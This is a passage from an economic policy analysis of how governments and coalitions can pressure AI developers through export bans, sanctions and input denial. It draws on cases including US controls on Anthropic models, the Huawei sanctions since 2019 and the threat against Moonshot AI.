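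On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to test important new models, faster warnings about serious misuse and ways to bypass safeguards, staff and computing for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. The order probably hastened some of these commitments, since the Commerce Secretary cited progress in the negotiations and the company's promise to work on security standards when he partly relaxed the ban. But Anthropic had been testing models with the government for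 nearly two years, so it might have made similar commitments anyway.

Authority over a firm is a powerful advantage, but the firm may still refuse some demands. The same government had less success a few months earlier, when it demanded more of Anthropic. The company went to court over the supply-chain designations instead of letting the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose. In June, by contrast, it could recover its newest products by adding a safeguard and cooperating more closely on security, without giving up a principle it had publicly defended.

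The June order also affected other developers, even though no other government joined it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to show the government what three new models could do before their wider release in July. The order led politicians abroad to call for alternatives to American AI, so a home state may weaken this power by using it.

### What a bloc with 30 percent of world GDP controls

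The D7, the alliance of democracies that Rasmussen has proposed, is the opposite case. It would have many members and much economic weight but no authority over the leading American developers. Its founding members would be Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* (2026) puts their combined GDP at about $36 trillion, or 30 percent of the world total. They would defend one another against economic coercion, align their export controls and invest jointly in AI.

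Rasmussen did not design the bloc to punish AI companies, and the outline gives no figures for its AI purchases or supplies. As a rough estimate, if Anthropic's foreign sales were spread across countries other than the United States and China in proportion to GDP, the bloc would account for about 53 percent of them, or around 18 percent of the company's total revenue at the 2025 regional shares. Rich countries may buy more AI per dollar of GDP, so the bloc's share could be higher. If it accounted for four-fifths of foreign sales, it would provide about 28 percent of total revenue.

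If a ban covered 18 percent of its revenue, the firm in the worked example would lose 10.8 by refusing, so it would accept a demand that cost 8 but not one that cost 12. The EU supplies more than half of the bloc's GDP. Without it, a ban by the other six would cover only about 8 percent of revenue, and the firm would refuse even the demand that cost 8. If only New Zealand stayed out, the firm's loss would barely change. The D7 would decide by supermajority, but a supermajority without the EU could do little to reduce an AI developer's sales.

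The bloc's control of inputs is more uneven. It would control ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which no other company makes, through the Netherlands. In 2025, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung produced around 80 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that leading AI chips need. With an elasticity of 6, withholding 80 percent of supply would multiply the cost of memory by 1.38. The price of a chip would rise less, because memory is only part of its cost.

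The bloc would have difficulty using these positions to put pressure on Anthropic, and might need American consent even to withhold inputs that only it supplies. ASML sells to chipmakers, and the Korean companies sell memory to chip designers such as Nvidia. The bloc would have to make these buyers promise not to supply Anthropic, or cut them off, which would hurt customers all over the world. The United States could forbid American companies to make such a promise. It could also retaliate against ASML, which depends on American technology and makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

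The table compares what the EU, two other proposed members and four outsiders could add to a coalition against Anthropic. The revenue estimates for the EU and India assume that foreign sales follow GDP.

| Member | Share of world GDP | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | About 0.2% | Almost no sales or essential supplies |
| Taiwan | Under 1% | Most of the world's advanced chipmaking |
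| South Korea | Under 2% | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| India | Under 4% | About 2 percent of revenue |
| European Union | About 17% | About 10 percent of revenue and ASML's machines |
| China | About 17% | No authorised sales, but some minerals that chipmakers need |
| United States | About 26% | Nearly two-thirds of revenue, most AI chip designs, the largest cloud companies and direct authority over Anthropic |

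How much the coalition's size matters depends on the target. If the target were Mistral, a French developer, the bloc would include the company's home state and could act as directly as the United States did in June. If it were DeepSeek or Zhipu, the bloc would have few sales to block, and the Netherlands already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

Taiwan would add less than one percentage point to the bloc's share of world GDP. But Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, so if it joined, the bloc could restrict new chips at the factory instead of waiting years for a shortage of lithography machines to take effect. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so its government would be among the least likely to use that power against an American company.

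## What lets a targeted firm hold out, and what exclusion costs the excluders

A coalition may control enough of a firm's sales or supplies to make refusal unprofitable and still fail. The firm may find customers, money or supplies elsewhere, or the coalition's members may decide the exclusion costs them too much.

### Customers, money and supplies outside the coalition

A large home market limits how much a firm can lose to foreign bans. Suppose the firm in the earlier examples, with revenue of 100 and a contribution margin of 60 percent, makes 70 percent of its sales at home. If every foreign government closed its market, the firm would lose 18 in contribution. To avoid that loss, it would accept a demand that cost 8 but not one that cost 20. The home market therefore protects the firm only from demands that cost more than its foreign sales contribute, and only as long as the home state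 stays out of the coalition.

The home state can also pay the firm to resist. If it gives the firm 16 a year whether or not the firm complies, the firm can survive larger losses, but it still does better by complying once the closed markets supply more than 13.3 percent of its revenue. If the state pays the 16 only while the firm refuses to comply, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Such help may come as cheap loans or government contracts, which are hard for outsiders to count. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Subsidies help less against input denial, because the firm cannot use them to buy chips that nobody will sell it.

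Holdouts can replace some of the lost customers, though they may insist on a discount because the firm has fewer places left to sell. A coalition that closes a quarter of the firm's market removes a contribution of 15. To make up that loss at a 20 percent discount, the firm would have to sell holdouts an extra 37.5 percent of its former worldwide volume. At half price, which barely covers the cost of serving customers, it would have to sell them an extra 150 percent. Holdouts can therefore keep a product in wide use without paying for research on the next one.

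Substitute suppliers may be good enough for some tasks but not others. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had taken more than half of their home market by July 2026, while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. Because the last suppliers matter most, even a modest domestic supply of good training chips would help a Chinese developer considerably.

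Some firms also get restricted supplies through intermediaries or rent them in other countries, so the coalition withholds less than its rules suggest until officials block those routes. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tried to do this in November 2026 by adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was a subsidiary of Alibaba, and the others had ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to buyers in China. In the rule, Commerce cites a risk of diversion but does not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its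 sales records, so Megaspeed lost this supplier 17 months before the listing.

### What published weights protect

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using the model even if they can no longer deal with the developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the attack. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the safeguards on leading models interfered with this work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines, working through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and keeping its sensitive data in-house.

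Zhipu had been on the Entity List for a year and a half by then. The listing did not stop an American company from using the model, though Zhipu earned no token fees from that use.

A ban can therefore hurt the developer without much reducing use of its model. Suppose customers in one country send 30 percent of their requests to the developer's own service and 70 percent to copies that other companies run. If the government bans dealings with the developer, its revenue there falls to zero, but its customers can move to the other hosts, so total use may hardly change. The ban puts some pressure on the developer, but less than if the developer had handled all the requests itself. If the government was worried that the model was dangerous, the ban achieves little unless it also covers the hosts.

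Published weights lose value as newer models appear. Uren cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Users can adapt an old model to new tasks, but few could afford to train its successor. The developer may not be able to train one either if it has lost its revenue and chips.

The home state can also close this route. Uren mentions reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on new open-weight models, which are becoming more dangerous as they become more capable. If it imposed these controls, Chinese developers would lose a way to reach foreign users that American sanctions cannot easily block.

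### Huawei since 2019

Huawei is the longest-running test of whether a large technology company can withstand this kind of exclusion. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, a few months after prosecutors accused it of evading US sanctions on Iran. Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones, which made the phones much less attractive abroad. Buyers in China were hardly affected, because Google's services were already unavailable there.

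The listing at first left a large gap, because Huawei designed its own phone chips and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, where the original rules mostly did not apply. In May and August 2020 the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule to close the gap, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. In November Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again.

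Several governments closed their markets to Huawei's 5G network equipment. Australia did so in August 2018, before the US listing. Britain and Sweden followed in 2020, and Canada in 2022. In 2024 Germany and its phone companies agreed that the companies would remove Huawei's parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

The table shows Huawei's results over this period. The figures up to 2021 come from Huawei's 2021 annual report, and those for 2022 to 2025 come from its latest one. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026.

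| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 604 | 47 |
| 2018 | 721 | 59 |
| 2019 | 859 | 63 |
| 2020 | 891 | 65 |
| 2021 | 637 | 114 |
| 2022 | 642 | 36 |
| 2023 | 704 | 87 |
| 2024 | 862 | 63 |
| 2025 | 881 | 68 |
| First half of 2026 | 468 | 24 |

Huawei's revenue grew in 2019 and 2020, then fell by 29 percent in 2021. Deccan Herald attributes the fall to the loss of advanced chips and Google's Android system. Sales of phones and other consumer products halved that year, while sales to telecoms carriers fell by only about 7 percent, even though several rich countries had closed their 5G markets. Losing access to chips and Android seems to have done much more damage than the 5G bans. However, the sale of Honor accounts for some of the lost revenue and helps explain the unusually high profit in 2021.

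By 2025 Huawei's revenue was within about 1 percent of its 2020 peak. If revenue had stayed at that peak, Huawei would have sold about 730 billion yuan (over $100 billion) more over the five years. Part of that shortfall is Honor's sales, which Huawei gave up. But the estimate also assumes no growth, and revenue had been growing by about 14 percent a year before the fall.

Huawei recovered mainly at home. China supplied about half of its revenue in 2018 and 70 percent in 2025, while revenue from the rest of the world fell from around 350 billion yuan to 265 billion. Huawei replaced Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, whose latest versions ran on more than 36 million devices by the end of 2025. It also expanded into car technology and solar power equipment, and its car and power businesses together made up 14 percent of its revenue that year.

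Chips took longer, and Huawei did not release a phone with an advanced processor made in China until August 2023, about three years after TSMC stopped supplying it. By February 2025, Fortune (2025) described the company as thriving. But Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak* estimates that it shipped just over 45 million phones in 2024 and names chip yields, the share of manufactured chips that work, as a constraint. Huawei had shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, including Honor's. It has continued to gain ground in China. TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026) reports that its shipments there rose while the whole market shrank.

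Huawei's Ascend chips have also become an important substitute for Nvidia's in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate China's AI server market. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend already outsells Nvidia there, though the company acknowledges that reliable figures are hard to collect. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the next model, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei is also looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt.

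Rebuilding has been expensive. Huawei (2026) reports spending 192 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 percent of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, that share rose to 26 percent, and profit fell by 36 percent even though revenue grew. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent* (2026) attributes the drop to research spending and soaring input costs.

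### What carries over to an AI developer

A Chinese AI developer has a large home market and a government that is unlikely to join a foreign coalition against it. An American developer facing only foreign sanctions would have similar protection. A developer in Canada or Israel could not count on its home customers in the same way.

Huawei was also much richer than most AI developers. It made a profit every year and had 357 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2020, about two and a half times what it spent on research the next year. Zhipu depends on investors, and an asset freeze could drive many of them away. Huawei could also rely on other products when its phone sales collapsed, while most AI developers sell little except access to their models.

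Time is also a bigger problem for an AI developer than it was for Huawei. Phone carriers use network equipment for years, and Huawei could keep selling that equipment while looking for new chips. AI models go out of date within months, so a developer that took three years to replace a lost supply, as Huawei did with its phone chips, would miss several generations of models.

A Chinese developer that loses American chips today can buy the Ascend chips that Huawei has spent years developing, and it doesn't need to design its own processor or operating system, as Huawei did. It can also keep foreign users by publishing its weights for download, whereas Huawei had to sell physical phones. The developer could therefore adapt faster than Huawei did, provided that domestic chipmakers can supply enough chips.

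### The threat to Moonshot AI

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days the model ranked near the top of several independent evaluations. American officials responded the following week by threatening sanctions and accusing Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, they said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese companies used covert, industrial-scale distillation to steal intellectual property.

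Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said that legitimate distillation produces smaller, more efficient models and is vital to open innovation. Distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation could let the government punish Moonshot without restricting open-weight models for everyone. But DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that President Trump also threatened to block American access to Chinese models, which would affect many developers whom nobody had accused of theft.

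China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation. In its reply, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry argues that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones to have been distilled from them. It also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies have distilled Chinese models, and promises to take "all measures necessary" if the United States does substantial harm to China's interests.

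Some American specialists also doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer had reason to support the accusation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Moonshot could have distilled Fable and still owed most of its success to its own work, so these doubts don't settle whether it broke any rules. But they could make a cascade less likely, because a government unsure of the evidence has less reason to copy an American sanction.

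The United States had considered similar measures before. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. As of June 2026, the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. It could quickly reverse that decision, so the companies and their partners could not assume the danger had passed.

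The Entity List additions in November did not include Moonshot, but its business partners may still react to the threat. DW reports that Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong by early 2027. Investors may pay less for the shares if they fear that the Treasury will later forbid Americans to hold them.

The effect of any sanction would depend on which one the government chose. An Entity List designation by itself restricts exports to the company, although Axios describes it as a way to cut off American access to a Chinese lab's models. An asset freeze would do more to stop payments from American customers and hosts. The threat also came only a few days before 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Publication would put the weights, which the United States might have wanted to control, out of its reach.

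### The loss of a good model

In its reply, the Chinese ministry also said that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models, because losing it would make them less competitive. The ministry had an obvious interest in citing the startups, but their objection is plausible. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 percent of customers the small advantage of leading American models is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

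A ban costs a buyer the difference between the banned model and the next best choice. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for a Chinese model and would have to pay $300,000 for an American one that does the same work. The ban costs the company $200,000 a year, while the Chinese developer loses $100,000 in revenue, or $60,000 in contribution at a 60 percent margin. If a third developer offers an equivalent model for $105,000, the ban costs the buyer only $5,000 a year, and the banned developer loses just as much as before. Governments can therefore exclude a developer most cheaply when it has close rivals.

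Hugging Face's experience shows that the alternatives can differ in more than price. A company that cannot run a suitable model on its own machines may have to send confidential data to a supplier or do without AI for some tasks. The losses are also uneven within a country. A few hundred startups may lose a great deal and lobby hard against the ban, while its benefits are spread over people who hardly notice them.

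### Why larger countries lose less

The home state can add to these costs by restricting trade with the countries that ban its firm. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) estimate how much production each of two countries would lose if the two stopped trading with each other altogether. They do this for all 3,160 possible pairs of 80 economies, using a 2022 table of what 50 industries in each economy buy and sell.

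In their model, a tenth of the trade between the two countries escapes the ban. Buyers and sellers try to move the rest to their existing partners elsewhere, but 30 percent of it finds no replacement. Prices stay fixed because the model describes the short run. A factory that is short of one input cannot fully use its other inputs, so it produces less and its customers run short. The losses spread through the network until they settle. The economists express each country's loss as a share of its total output.

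If two countries stopped trading with each other, the more vulnerable one would lose 4.4 times as large a share of its output as the other in the median pair. The losses would be close to balanced in only about one pair in seven. The United States would lose a smaller share than any of its 79 partners, and China would lose a smaller share than every partner except the United States. In a cutoff between those two, China would lose about 1.4 percent of its output and the United States about 0.6 percent.

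Size protects a country mainly because the same loss is a smaller part of a larger economy. If an economy of 500 and an economy of 100 each lose 2, the larger one loses 0.4 percent and the smaller one 2 percent. Bhattathiripad and Veetil express this as

ratio of percentage losses = ratio of sizes × ratio of money losses.

In the median pair of countries, one economy is about five times as large as the other, but their monetary losses differ by a factor of only 1.3. The larger country therefore loses a smaller share of its economy in 94 percent of pairs.

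What the countries trade matters more when they are similar in size. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but it buys mostly fuel and ores from Australia, and its factories cannot easily do without them. If the two stopped trading, South Korea would lose 1.2 percent of its output and Australia 0.8 percent. The larger economy would lose the greater share of its output in 23 percent of pairs where neither economy is more than twice the other's size.

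Estimates of which side loses more are steadier than estimates of how much it loses. When the economists varied their main assumptions, the weaker side stayed the same in at least 99 percent of pairs, but the losses rose almost in proportion to the share of trade that was not replaced.

These results are for an end to all trade, so applying them to a ban on one AI developer is an extrapolation. Such a ban would reduce output far less. The results are more useful for judging how much damage the developer's home state could threaten in return. The table gives the estimated percentage loss of output for four countries that might join a coalition.

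| Country | Its loss without US trade | US loss | Its loss without Chinese trade | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Japan | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| India | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Canada would lose 9.3 percent of its output if its trade with the United States ended, while the United States would lose 1 percent. A Canadian government might agree that an American developer was dangerous and still decide it could not afford a ban.

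### Retaliation and blocking laws

A home state can retaliate against selected members instead of the whole coalition. Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 45 decisions to restrict trade made between 1998 and 2022. Governments that acted first were on the stronger side of the trading relationship in 32 of 36 cases, while those that retaliated were on the weaker side in six of nine. In the other three retaliations, Russia was on the stronger side because it picked smaller opponents from the coalition that had sanctioned it, first Latvia and Estonia, then Ukraine, and later Poland and Bulgaria.

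Retaliation can also affect people outside the two countries involved. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that China's June 2026 measure against ten American entities forbade people and organisations anywhere in the world from transferring Chinese-made dual-use goods to them. Traders in third countries therefore had to consider Chinese rules as well as American ones.

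Some governments use blocking laws, which forbid companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 and extended it in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The law applies only to the foreign measures it lists, so the EU would have to amend it to cover a new ban on an AI developer. In 2021 China issued blocking rules and passed a law that lets Chinese companies sue businesses that carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against them.

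A blocking law makes it more expensive for a supplier to leave. In the earlier example, the cloud company earned $60 million a year from Norvane and stood to lose $900 million if country B punished it for staying, so it would leave if the chance of punishment was above 6.7 percent. Suppose country A passes a blocking law, and the company estimates a 50 percent chance of losing $240 million there if it drops Norvane. The expected cost of leaving rises to $180 million, which is the $60 million in lost earnings plus an expected loss of $120 million in A. The company would then leave only if the chance of punishment in B was above 20 percent.

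The law does not help much if the company has far more to lose in B. After 2018 many large European companies left Iran despite the EU's law because the American market was worth much more to them. A company can also give a commercial reason for leaving, which makes it hard to prove that it was obeying a foreign sanction.

### The search for alternatives after June 2026

When the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, it also gave foreign customers a reason to worry about every American developer. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank says that businesses cannot rely on something that could be switched off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says in the same article that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and that open models gain an advantage because no government can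 shut off access to them.

Former officials gave similar warnings. Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary during Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, compares the order to those leaks in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. Reports that American intelligence agencies collected data from US internet companies led European customers to look for other suppliers, and the distrust lasted for years after the government changed its practices. Saif Khan, who also worked at the Commerce Department, expects much of the world to be somewhat more likely now to choose Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

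There is less evidence that customers have left. Kerry counts 46 countries with government money in about 135 sovereign AI projects, but many of those projects must have begun before June. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast in the quarter after the order. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, weeks after the order, and 35 countries signed a related American declaration on AI. These governments seem to want alternatives without giving up American technology in the meantime.

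Building the alternatives will take years and may not end the dependence. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. The United States could still restrict those chips. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI computing centres with up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

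Even a weak alternative can be useful. A hospital system that has tested an open-weight model as a backup may be able to switch within days if it loses its American supplier. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback and making it easier to move work between suppliers. If many customers did this, each American cutoff would have less effect. The United States would then have reduced its future power over foreign users by restricting two models for less than three weeks.

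### How unequal costs break a coalition

A coalition can fall apart even when its members benefit as a group. Suppose three countries each value excluding a firm at 10, and exclusion costs them 2, 4 and 8. All three gain until the home state imposes tariffs that cost the third country another 3. Its cost is now 11, so it leaves, although the group's total benefit of 30 still far exceeds its total cost of 17.

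The other two countries could keep the third in the coalition by paying it 2. The third country would then have a net gain of 1, and the other two would still have a net gain of 12 between them. Without cost sharing, the home state can break the coalition by adding just over 2 to the third country's costs. If the members share all costs, it has to add more than 16, because the coalition breaks only when the total cost exceeds 30. Cost sharing therefore makes retaliation against one small member almost as expensive for the home state as retaliation against the whole group.

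Members of a coalition against an AI developer can share costs without handing over cash. When China restricted trade with Lithuania in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan, Taiwan offered Lithuania a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. If the developer's home state stopped accepting one member's goods, other members could buy them, or give that member's businesses access to computing and replacement models. Brookings recommends binding, reciprocal public procurement among Europe, Japan and South Korea to give their AI suppliers dependable customers. Brookings does not propose this for sanctions, but it could also make it cheaper to do without a banned supplier.

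Cost sharing creates disputes. A country may exaggerate its losses to get more compensation, and those that lose little may refuse to pay after the first year. Compensation may also come too late for a company that has already lost its export market. And if the exclusion costs the group more than it is worth, sharing the cost won't make it worthwhile.

### The case for delaying a firm

Some supporters of partial exclusion would accept all this and still favour it. They want to slow the firm down, and don't expect it to give in or go bankrupt. A delay would give governments time to write rules, let security teams fix weaknesses and help rival developers stay ahead. On this view, the sanctions on Huawei at least partly worked, because its AI chips still trailed Nvidia's best seven years after the listing, however much its revenue had recovered.

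Suppose a coalition excludes a developer for 24 months and delays its next important model by six. For the exclusion to be worthwhile, each month of delay must be worth more than four months of the coalition's costs. That could be the case if the model would help people carry out serious cyberattacks and the coalition used the six months to protect hospitals and power grids, but the exclusion would be a poor choice if nobody used the time. For a developer whose open-weight models already trail the best closed models by four to seven months, a further six-month delay would roughly double the gap.

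A small coalition can still pass this test if its costs are also small. If half the members bear half the cost and cause half the delay, they get the same delay per unit of cost as the full coalition. A small coalition is more likely to achieve this by closing its markets than by withholding supplies, because the firm can replace most of what a few suppliers withhold.

The delay may also be shorter than it appears. Graylin told DW that American chip controls had forced Chinese labs to work more creatively and efficiently, and they can keep those methods if they later get better chips. The United States also slowed Huawei for several years, but in those years Huawei built much of the chip supply that Zhipu, Moonshot and other Chinese developers could turn to if they lost access to American technology.
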